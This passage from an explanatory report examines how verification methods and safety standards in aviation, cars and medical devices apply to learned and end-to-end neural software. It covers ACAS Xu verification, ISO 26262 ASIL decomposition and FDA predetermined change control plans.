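| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
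| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counter-example found | 11 hours |

The counter-example was as useful as the proofs, because it confirmed a discrepancy with the table that had also shown up in simulation, and the developers could correct it by retraining. Katz and colleagues also note that the proofs are not strictly guaranteed to be correct, because the program used rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the rounding errors small.

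Reluplex could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could, but networks for driving or vision are far larger still. Katz and colleagues showed that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and each extra ReLU node can double the work in the worst case. Using small separate networks greatly reduces that worst case. Checking 45 networks of 300 nodes takes at most 45 × 2³⁰⁰ cases, whereas checking a single network with all 13,500 nodes could take 2¹³⁵⁰⁰. Newer tools scale better by approximating the network's behaviour. However, Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance which found that no existing tool was both scalable and complete, meaning able to settle every question.

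Another obstacle, which a larger computer would not remove, is stating the requirement mathematically. Engineers can state the ACAS Xu properties as ranges of a few numbers, such as distance and speed, but they have no way to write "the runway is to the left" as ranges of pixel values. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images, but someone still has to express the requirement in terms of the image.

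### When the requirement is wrong

Even for ACAS Xu, the proved properties describe only part of the desired behaviour. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the 45 networks with the original tables. The networks gave the same advisory in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table said "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those that called for a turn. An average over all situations can therefore hide poor agreement in the ones that matter most. These figures can still be consistent with the good results in simulation, because a weak left turn counts as an error if the table says strong left but may still avoid the collision, and the system can correct itself a moment later.

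One remedy is a "safety net", which combines a network with a small table of all the inputs the network gets wrong. The system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified collision-avoidance systems and checked every point in the original tables, so the combined system matches them exactly at those points. This method relies on the original table to supply the correct answer for every listed situation, and developers of driving software have no such table.

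Boniol and colleagues replaced the network with decision diagrams, a conventional data structure that merges repeated patterns. This reduced each table from 944 megabytes to less than 3 without changing any advisories. The diagrams leave out the scores, which the system needs when it meets several intruders at once. But for encounters with one intruder, the network's main advantage over conventional software has largely disappeared.

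The researchers also used the diagrams to check the Reluplex properties against the tables, and four of the ten failed for at least one table. Differences in scope may explain some of these failures, since Katz and colleagues proved several properties for only a single network, and one property concerns a score that the diagrams do not store. But Boniol and colleagues confirmed that their counter-examples were real violations in the tables. A verifier cannot determine whether the reference system behaves wrongly in those situations or the properties were poor requirements.

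A wrong assumption at this stage can have serious consequences, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a conventional, separately defined function that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

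Boeing's hazard assessment had classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic, assuming pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. A 2019 review by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. The tests did not reproduce the sensor fault, which in the accidents also set off several other warnings and distracted the crews. The same year, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA never evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function.

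The software did what its requirements specified. The error was in the hazard assessment behind those requirements, so traceability and structural coverage, which compare code with requirements, could not have exposed it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the hazard. Certifying by parts therefore depends on an initial judgement about the whole aircraft and its crew, and good evidence about each part cannot correct that judgement.

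The accidents do not show that an end-to-end system would have been safer. Its developers would also have had to judge how pilots would respond, and a network could also have learned to rely on one sensor. Having separate parts helped after the crashes, because investigators could trace the failure to a particular function, sensor and assumption, and Boeing could change MCAS to compare two sensors and activate only once per event. The FAA still kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, partly because reviewers also examined other parts of the flight control system.

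## How do automotive safety standards treat learned driving software?

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for malfunctioning electronics, starts with the behaviour of the whole vehicle and works down to individual pieces of software, much as the aviation guidelines do. Engineers can carry out the early steps for any car design because those steps concern only what the car does. The later steps assume that the software has separate parts.

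### From a hazard to a grade

Engineers begin with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they combine each possible malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from 1 to 3 and measures how badly people could be hurt. Exposure runs from 1 to 4 and measures how often the car is in that situation. Controllability runs from 1 to 3, with 3 meaning that the driver or other road users could hardly ever prevent the harm.

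The three ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the standard's version of an assurance level. ISO 26262 uses a lookup table, which gives the same result as adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, and needs only the manufacturer's normal quality control. The ratings below are illustrative.

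| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian in a city street | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same failure, with an attentive driver who can usually brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| The car brakes hard for no reason with another car close behind | 2 | 3 | 3 | B |

Removing the driver therefore raises the grade even if the software is unchanged. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier analysis that identified this as a main difficulty in applying ISO 26262 to autonomous cars, because the driver had always been part of the safety concept.

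For each serious hazard, engineers write a safety goal, such as "the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path". The goal inherits the hazard's ASIL, as does every requirement that engineers derive from the goal and allocate to a part. The software's design matters at this stage because, as *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes, ISO 26262 explicitly requires evidence for software components, including their safety requirements, verification of each unit and tests of the combined units.

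Part 6 of the standard lists methods for this work and marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither, depending on the ASIL. At ASIL C, for example, the only highly recommended mechanism for handling errors is graceful degradation, in which the system falls back to a reduced but safe service. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

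ISO 26262 allows engineers to divide a strict requirement between two independent parts, a step known as ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become D and QM, C and A, or B and B. If QM counts as 0 and A through D count as 1 through 4, the two grades must add up to 4. Each part must be able to meet the requirement by itself.

For example, two channels can share the requirement to brake for a pedestrian. One uses a camera and a neural network that requests braking when it detects a person. The other uses radar and a conventional program that requests braking when any obstacle is within stopping distance. Either request can trigger the brakes on its own, so engineers can develop each channel to ASIL B. The small piece of software that passes the requests to the brakes stays at ASIL D because both channels depend on it.

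The engineers must then look for anything that could disable both channels at once, such as a shared power supply, processor or code library. They must remove each shared weakness or develop the shared element to ASIL D. They must also address unnecessary braking, a separate hazard that becomes more likely when either channel can apply the brakes.

An end-to-end network might also have two outputs that can each trigger braking, such as a list of pedestrians and a map of occupied ground. But both outputs depend on the same early layers, and developers trained them together on the same data. If that data contained too few wheelchair users, both outputs could miss one. The developer cannot show that a fault in one output would leave the other working, so the whole network remains at ASIL D.

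Decomposition is still possible outside the network. Borg and colleagues describe a proposal to develop a complex control function to QM and surround it with a simpler "safety cage" that has a higher ASIL. If the original requirement is ASIL D, the cage would have to meet it at ASIL D without relying on the network.

### How much of the standard fits a neural network?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) is an early and detailed comparison of machine learning with the standard's first edition, published in 2011. Part 6 of that edition listed 75 software techniques, 34 for individual units and 41 for the architecture that joins them. Salay and colleagues assessed the 34 unit techniques and judged that about 40% of them did not apply to a learned component at all.

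Some techniques, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, carry over unchanged because they treat the component as a black box. Fault injection also works, since engineers can break a network's connections or randomly change its weights to see what happens. Others, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together, need adapting. A rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no equivalent in a network. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over unchanged were for the lower ASILs, which cover lower-risk hazards.

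The 40% figure applies to a modular system with learned parts, because Salay and colleagues assumed that conventional code would connect the components. An end-to-end network also lacks the architecture to which the other 41 techniques apply. An engineer might find a region that appears to detect lanes, but that structure arose in training rather than by design, and retraining on slightly different data could change it arbitrarily. ISO 26262 also requires developers to limit the size of components and give each a coherent purpose, and a single network that does all the driving is the extreme case of what this rule is meant to prevent.

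Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end learning. In their conclusion, they went further and recommended allowing machine learning only at the component level. Both are proposals to change the standard and do not show that the existing text prohibited end-to-end systems.

They objected to the architecture. They thought machine learning might be necessary for functions that engineers cannot fully specify, such as recognising pedestrians, and they proposed partial specifications for these. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall could filter out some false detections. The standard could still require conventional programming for functions that engineers can fully specify. In a car, this would favour learned perception with a conventional planner, at least for the parts of planning that engineers can specify.

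Borg and colleagues found similar uncertainty among practitioners. They held six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry and surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the automotive sector. Twenty-nine respondents said their organisations considered learned features particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared. The respondents were a convenience sample from 2017, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning.

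Workshop participants also listed questions that ISO 26262 left open. They did not know whether a network counted as a unit or a larger component, what test coverage meant for it, or which measure of accuracy to put in its requirements. They also asked whether an assessor could treat a network's mistakes as hardware failures. The standard sets target rates for random hardware failures but treats software faults as design errors to prevent or remove. A network that is known to be wrong some of the time resembles hardware in that some failures are expected.

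However, the hardware targets are very demanding. At ASIL D, the target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. A network that classifies ten images a second makes 36,000 classifications an hour. If every misclassification counted as a dangerous failure, the network could make only one in

36,000 × 100,000,000 = 3.6 trillion

classifications. Most single errors are harmless, because the next image corrects them, but the developer would then have to show which sequences of errors are dangerous and how often they occur. Borg and colleagues concluded that the gap between machine learning and ISO 26262 called for new standards, because incremental updates would not close it.

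### Looking for modules inside a trained network

Some researchers have tried to recover separate parts after training. Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, who worked for the automotive supplier Continental, start from the observation that networks often represent human concepts internally. To find a concept such as "foot", engineers collect the outputs *a* of one of the network's layers for many images and train a simple classifier on them:

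score = w · a + b.

A high score means that the concept is present. If the classifier works well, the direction *w* shows how the layer represents the concept.

Engineers would then use such concepts to decide where to split the network. They would identify what the network had learned, remove its weak connections, and find a point where one side turns images into concepts and the other interprets them. They would split the network there, retrain the pieces if necessary, and assess each one separately. The concepts would also help with mathematical proof, because engineers could state a rule such as "keep a safe distance from obstacles" in terms of an intermediate output that represents obstacles.

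Schwalbe and Schels tested only the search for concepts. They used a small network that classified 15 kinds of German traffic sign with 98.2% accuracy, and looked for the digits on speed limit signs. For the digit 3, the location found by their best method had an average overlap of 0.47 with the true position, where 1 would be perfect. They did not split the network, and they left the harder problem of detecting pedestrians for later work.

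Even after a successful split, the system would lose any cues that the named concepts leave out, which is the usual drawback of a modular interface. If other connections carried those cues around the named concepts, an assessor could not treat the pieces as separate.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) divide the hazard analysis of an end-to-end driving model into parts but leave the network whole. UniSTPA extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which engineers look for unsafe commands and trace their causes without assuming that a component has failed. Earlier uses of STPA treated an end-to-end model as a single controller. Kou and colleagues examine its perception, navigation, and prediction and planning modules, and the stages at which developers collect data, train the model and verify it. In a case study of a highway driving function, they traced possible unsafe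 commands to causes such as poorly designed training scenes.

The method needs a jointly trained model that still has named modules, so it is less useful for a network without them. The case study identifies hazards but does not show how likely they are. Kou and colleagues write that end-to-end driving still lacked a dedicated safety framework.

### Standards that begin with behaviour

A planner can cause a crash even if nothing malfunctions. In *DriveSafer*, Sural and Rajkumar (2026) found that end-to-end planners that generate driving paths had many catastrophic failures in dangerous situations, often because the path broke physical or safety constraints. They added safety constraints during training and guidance while the planner was running. On the NAVSIM benchmark, this reduced catastrophic failures by 48% compared with DiffusionDrive, an existing planner. The original planner did what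 it was trained to do, so looking for a broken component would not have revealed the problem.

ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, addresses this kind of hazard. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which concerns harm from a function that works as designed but is inadequate for the situation. Low sun that hides a pedestrian from a camera is an example of a "triggering condition" under the standard.

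According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard has nine normative clauses that cover a system's whole life. The developer of an end-to-end planner would have to specify what the planner should do and where, search for triggering conditions, and test it under them. If the risk is too high, the developer can improve the system or restrict its use, for example by excluding certain roads or weather. The developer must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and monitor the system after release.

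A developer can do all of this with evidence about the whole car. The hard part is showing that the search found enough of the dangerous situations. Guan and colleagues note that the public evidence for end-to-end planners is still mostly benchmark results. A benchmark can show that one planner is better than another on a fixed set of situations, but an argument for release also has to cover situations outside that set.

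ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both earlier standards to AI. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) record lists it as published in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that developers derive the AI system's safety requirements from those allocated to it by the rest of the safety process, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and weaknesses found during operation. They must also justify their training and test data. For an end-to-end planner, this means showing that recorded and simulated driving adequately represents the operating domain.

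ISO/PAS 8800 sets objectives but leaves the choice of methods to the developer. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes this as a gap, because developers aren't told how to verify or measure the objectives. The specification also covers machine learning in general, without detailing deep neural networks.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets and assigned some of them to the AI component. It argues that this has not happened for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. In an end-to-end car, the AI component does nearly all the driving, so its target would be close to the whole vehicle's. The developer would again face the impractical amount of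 testing that such a target requires.

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the US safety organisation UL, goes furthest in separating safety from architecture. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as a non-prescriptive framework based on evidence-based safety arguments. The developer can choose any design but must write a safety case for the complete autonomous product. An end-to-end planner is acceptable in principle, but its developer has to explain what the car does when the planner fails and why the evidence is sufficient, and a list of completed methods can't make up for a weak argument.

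Newer standards still require some component-level evidence. ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 specification, covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles (Level 4 cars need no human fallback within their operating domain). It treats AI algorithms as software components that need their own safety documents and validation, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025).

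### Safety cases for end-to-end driving

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Warwick and Wayve, applied their framework to Wayve's AV2.0, which they describe as a single neural network that performs all driving tasks. The network has no modules to argue about separately, so they divided the work of building and operating it. They split the top claim, that the vehicle is acceptably safe, into claims about requirements, testing and operation after release. They then split these into 15 stages, such as planning the tests or handling incidents.

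At each stage, the developer must justify the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and show how each was checked. That makes ten smaller arguments per stage, or 150 in total. For example, the developer might support an argument about materials with a report that scores the training data, and an argument about people with a check of the test manager's qualifications. The framework also records "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false.

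This gives an assessor a traceable file without dividing the network. But the published case study covers only three parts of the safety case, and most of the evidence it describes concerns how the company works. A qualified test manager and a well-documented data set make a good result more likely, but they do not show how often the car will fail to brake. Chen and colleagues write that it is difficult to justify an end-to-end system with standards alone, because the technology lacks validated standards.

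*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety argument by function and situation. It studies SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and explanations. Someone could be standing behind a car that uses such a model when a passenger tells it to reverse.

Yu and colleagues listed five functions, including reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. Following the opening steps of ISO 26262, they worked out what could happen if each function failed in each situation, rated the hazards and wrote safety goals. They also added a list of safe instructions, because a car that rejected every instruction would never reach its destination. Their safety case has separate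 claims for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones in particular situations.

This approach evaluates the system by function, and it shows that engineers can apply the standard's hazard analysis to a learned system without dividing it into modules. However, the safety case covers SimLingo only in a driving simulator, where other road users behave randomly. It does not show that the car would be safe on a road, or that the available tests would satisfy an assessor at ASIL D.

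### Do the standards exclude end-to-end planning?

A strict reader of ISO 26262 could conclude that it rules out end-to-end learned driving software. A planner that can steer into a pedestrian will usually have ASIL D requirements. Part 6 expects small components with their own specifications and tests, which a single network does not have, and the developer cannot lower the ASIL grade by decomposition inside the network. Salay and colleagues describe end-to-end learning as incompatible with the standard's assumptions, which supports this reading.

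The standards can also be read as making the evidence harder to produce without ruling out the design. ISO 26262 allows developers to use methods outside its lists if they explain how those methods meet the underlying requirement. Its hazard analysis works for any architecture, and the later standards allow arguments about data, behaviour and operation. All of these standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes them binding.

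The second reading fits the texts better. None of these standards prohibits an end-to-end planner, and UL 4600 was written to leave the design open. But being allowed to propose another method is of limited use if nobody has agreed what method would be good enough. A planner with ASIL D requirements and no independent check could still be effectively excluded.

The main unresolved question is how a learned part earns an ASIL. CARIAD's *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify this. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, proposes adding stages for data preparation, model training and deployment to the development process. Developers would test the output of each stage for properties such as robustness, and a part tested with more effective methods would earn a higher ASIL. CARIAD reports that Volkswagen teams already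 use the approach, but its account does not include evidence that a network graded ASIL D in this way would fail less often than one graded ASIL B.

The third edition of ISO 26262 may provide an answer. In early 2024, UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* predicted publication in 2027 and said the new edition would adapt Part 6 to machine learning, with guidance on training data. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* page lists the new Part 6 as a draft at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment and vote. A separate ISO project on applying ISO/PAS 8800 to automotive examples began only in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a page from the German standards body DIN.

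## How do medical device rules handle learned software that changes?

Medical device makers, like aircraft and car makers, grade software by the harm it could cause. Since 2022, US law has let device makers agree with the regulator in advance on later changes to a model, whereas the first issue of the aviation standard will cover only frozen models.

### Safety classes and segregation

IEC 62304 is the main international standard for medical device software. The International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2006 and amended it in 2015. Under it, manufacturers give each software system one of three classes, based on the worst harm a failure could cause. They assume the software will fail and consider what harm could still occur after any protection outside the software has acted.

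| Class | Worst harm from a failure | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| A | No unacceptable risk | Written requirements, tests of the whole software system, controlled release |
| B | Non-serious injury | The same, plus a documented architecture, verification of each unit and tests of the combined units |
| C | Death or serious injury | The same as B, plus a detailed design for each unit and its interfaces |

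An infusion pump that delivers too much of a drug can kill a patient, so its software starts in class C. Every software item in the pump inherits that class, including the program that dims the screen at night. To put the dimmer in a lower class, the manufacturer must segregate it from the critical items, for example by running it on a separate processor, and document why a fault in it could not affect them. If the dimmer shares a processor with the critical items, the manufacturer has to show that it cannot overwrite the stored prescription or use computing time that the dose check needs. The dimmer can then drop to class A, which requires no architecture document or unit tests.

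Segregation also helps developers of learned software if the learned part is kept separate. A network that recommends a flow rate might qualify for a lower class if an independent limiter stops the pump from exceeding the prescription. But if one network sets the flow, raises the alarms and dims the screen, all of it belongs in class C, just as a single driving network stays at ASIL D. Its developer would also have to write a detailed design for each unit, which is as hard for a trained network as writing the low-level requirements in aviation.

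### Three routes to the US market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the "predicate". The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that its device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

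If a new type of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, its manufacturer can request De Novo classification. The FDA then decides what controls would give reasonable assurance that such devices are safe and effective. These can include special controls written for that type of device, such as particular performance tests. Later devices can use the first as a predicate.

Devices in class III, the highest US risk class, generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety and effectiveness with its own scientific evidence, and usually needs clinical studies to do so. (US device classes I to III are separate from the software classes in IEC 62304.)

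Very few AI devices take this last route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide, cites a study of 691 AI devices, of which 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

None of the three routes requires modular software, because the FDA's decision concerns the finished device. But the 510(k) route favours narrow functions. A program that looks for one condition on one type of scan is much more likely to have a predicate than one that answers any question about any scan.

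### Why retraining is a problem

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. After a 510(k) clearance, the manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application. The manufacturer records smaller changes in its own files.

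Retraining usually exceeds these thresholds because it is meant to change how the device performs. The simplest response is to freeze the model and collect improvements for an occasional new submission. A small, replaceable part also makes frequent changes easier to justify, as in aircraft and cars.

### What a change control plan contains

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the FDA review certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the device law.

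Under section 515C, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change consistent with its authorised plan. The device must already be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get clearance for a poor device by promising to improve it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes.

The law also allows competitors to use an updated device as a predicate, or basis for comparison, only in the version that the FDA originally reviewed. Otherwise, a new device could be cleared by comparison with a version that no reviewer had seen, then change under its own plan and become the predicate for another. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) adds that an updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

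The FDA issued its final guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024. It issued a revised version on 18 August 2025, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The revision, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), recommends that a plan have the same three parts as in the 2024 text: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

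The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting images from additional scanners, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. The manufacturer must say how often it expects to update the software, whether every device will receive the same update, and whether updates will install automatically.

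The FDA allows automatic changes in principle, so a device with a predetermined change control plan does not have to use a frozen model. The agency treats automatic changes as more complex than manual ones and suggests that manufacturers set limits on how far they can go.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data handling, the retraining method, performance tests and the release of the update. Test data must be independent of the training data and should generally come from different hospitals or other sites. The manufacturer compares the new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against a series of small declines that each look acceptable. If a change fails its preset criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the result and abandon the change.

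The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change individually, then examines how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The FDA also recommends a traceability table that links every planned change to its data, retraining, testing and release methods. The table works like the usual tracing of requirements to tests, but it covers versions of the device that do not exist yet.

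If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the FDA would generally consider the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court order. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new submission.

### A retrained image classifier

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. The manufacturer's plan covers retraining the model to raise its sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes it detects) and making it compatible with more X-ray machines.

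The guidance uses letters in place of percentages, so suppose that the original sensitivity is 90% and the plan requires the new version to be clearly better. The manufacturer retrains the model and tests it on 100 new X-rays with misplaced tubes. It detects 94. The 95% confidence interval for a measured proportion *p* from *n* cases is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here runs from about 89% to 99%. Since the interval includes 90%, the result could be luck. If the model detects 376 out of 400, the proportion is still 94%, but the interval narrows to between 92% and 96%, and the new version passes.

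A model could achieve high sensitivity by flagging nearly every X-ray, so the FDA also expects the manufacturer to check that the model still meets the specifications outside the planned change. If it does, the manufacturer can update the labelling, record the change and release the new version without another submission.

Suppose the manufacturer uses the same images to train the model to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest. Even if the new function is as accurate as the old one, it needs a new submission because the plan didn't cover it.

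A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the protocol describes. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the "correct" answers) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs to make a new submission.

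The FDA's patient monitoring example is closer to the difficulty with general models. A manufacturer retrains software that detects when a patient in intensive care is becoming unstable. The new version can predict instability before it begins, which the old version could not do and nobody had planned. The manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise this ability. The example focuses on the new claim and does not cover how a manufacturer should look for new abilities it does not want to advertise.

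### Bounded parts and general models

The feeding tube program is easy to fit into a plan because it has one task with a measurable right answer. A general model that reads scans, drafts reports and answers patients' questions would need acceptance criteria for all of these, since retraining it for one could change the others. Even if retraining did no harm, more tests would mean more chances of a false alarm. If each test had a 5% chance of wrongly failing an unchanged function, and the tests were independent, a model with 20 functions would pass all of them only

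0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

of the time. The manufacturer could make each test more reliable by collecting more data, but it would have to do so for all 20 functions. For open-ended answers to patients, it may not even be able to write a complete list of functions to test.

The guidance does not require a modular architecture. It allows a manufacturer to change the number of layers in a network if the plan justifies this, and it says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. A developer could evaluate each function of a single network with several outputs, or freeze the shared layers and retrain only the layers that produce one output. A modular product must still be tested as a whole, because the FDA expects plans to cover the entire device after each change. The rules create pressure towards narrow, measurable functions, and separate modules are one way to obtain them. Separate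 modules also make it easier to argue that a change in one function has not affected the others.

Actual plans can be narrower still. The plan for UpDoc, an insulin management app cleared in December 2025, permits five categories of change, such as supporting more types of insulin, and all changes must stay within the cleared dosing logic (FDA, 2025).

### When a supplier changes the model

A plan assumes that the manufacturer decides when the model changes. This may not be true if the device sends its inputs to a general model that another company runs. That company could update the model overnight to make it better at programming, and the update could also change how it summarises a patient's symptoms.

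IEC 62304 has rules for bought-in software, which it calls "software of unknown provenance". For classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what it needs the software to do and check the supplier's published list of known faults. It must also record which version it uses. These duties suit a database or an operating system, but they give less protection with a learned model because the supplier may have no list of the inputs that the latest version handles worse than the previous one.

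According to Covington's summary of the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, the agency's position is that a device manufacturer must evaluate the finished device, even if it relies on someone else's model. The FDA has asked for comments on how manufacturers could detect and respond to supplier updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. A contract might require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available. A technical control could block any version that the manufacturer has not tested.

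Both measures make the supplier's model something like a frozen part again, but only while the supplier supports the old version. When support ends, the manufacturer has to qualify a replacement, which may be difficult under a PCCP because the modification protocol should explain how all the training, tuning and test data relate to one another. A manufacturer that has never seen the supplier's training data cannot show that the data excluded its own test cases.

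The FDA has suggested that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency. Device manufacturers could then cite this information with the supplier's permission. This could provide some of the missing information without revealing the supplier's secrets to its customers. But a supplier that earns little from medical devices may see no reason to take part. These proposals are for discussion and are not policy.

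### How many devices have a plan?

The FDA's public list contained 1,614 AI devices in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms.

Few of these devices have a PCCP. The consultancy Innolitics found that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025 (10.2%) had one, according to IntuitionLabs. MedTech Dive reports 331 AI devices authorised that year, so the exact share depends on which devices are counted. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined devices from 2023 to 2025 and also found that most manufacturers did not use the plans. They called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance.

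Most AI devices still reach the US market without advance permission for significant changes, but their manufacturers are not necessarily stuck with outdated models. Some may have no plans to retrain, while others may find an occasional 510(k) cheaper than specifying every change in advance. The final guidance was also new in 2025, and many of that year's devices must have been in development before it appeared.

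### Changes under EU law

In the European Union, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority designates to assess products) examines most diagnostic and treatment software before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, the manufacturer of a device in the highest risk class needs the notified body's approval for any change that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. For most other software that a notified body has assessed, the manufacturer must report plans for substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The notified body then decides whether it needs to do further checks.

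Legislators adopted the regulation without an equivalent of section 515C. A manufacturer can discuss planned retraining with its notified body, but it has no general statutory right to make a significant change under a previously approved plan.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to the American approach. It requires a new assessment of a high-risk AI system after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after sale, it exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment. These duties had not begun to apply to medical devices by October 2026. The exemption covers only the AI Act's own assessment, so a manufacturer may still need its notified body's approval for an exempt change under the device regulation.

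## In what form has generative AI passed medical device review?

Generative models produce new text, images or other content, whereas most earlier medical AI classified or measured something in its input. In November 2024, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee held its first meeting, to discuss medical devices that use generative models. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, told the committee that the agency had received about a thousand submissions for AI devices since 1995, according to the FDA transcript. At the time, the agency had not authorised a generative AI device, and in September 2026 MedTech Dive published a statement that it still had not.

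UpDoc, an insulin management app that the FDA cleared in December 2025, seems to contradict this because the company says the app uses large language models. Whether it counts as a generative device depends on what those models do in the app.

### Why generative devices were hard to review

FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), the background paper for the meeting, explains why generative devices are hard to test. Users can type or say almost anything to them, so the FDA considers it unreasonable to test everything a user might enter. A slight change of wording can also change the answer. By contrast, a program that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes receives only one kind of image, so testers can collect a representative set.

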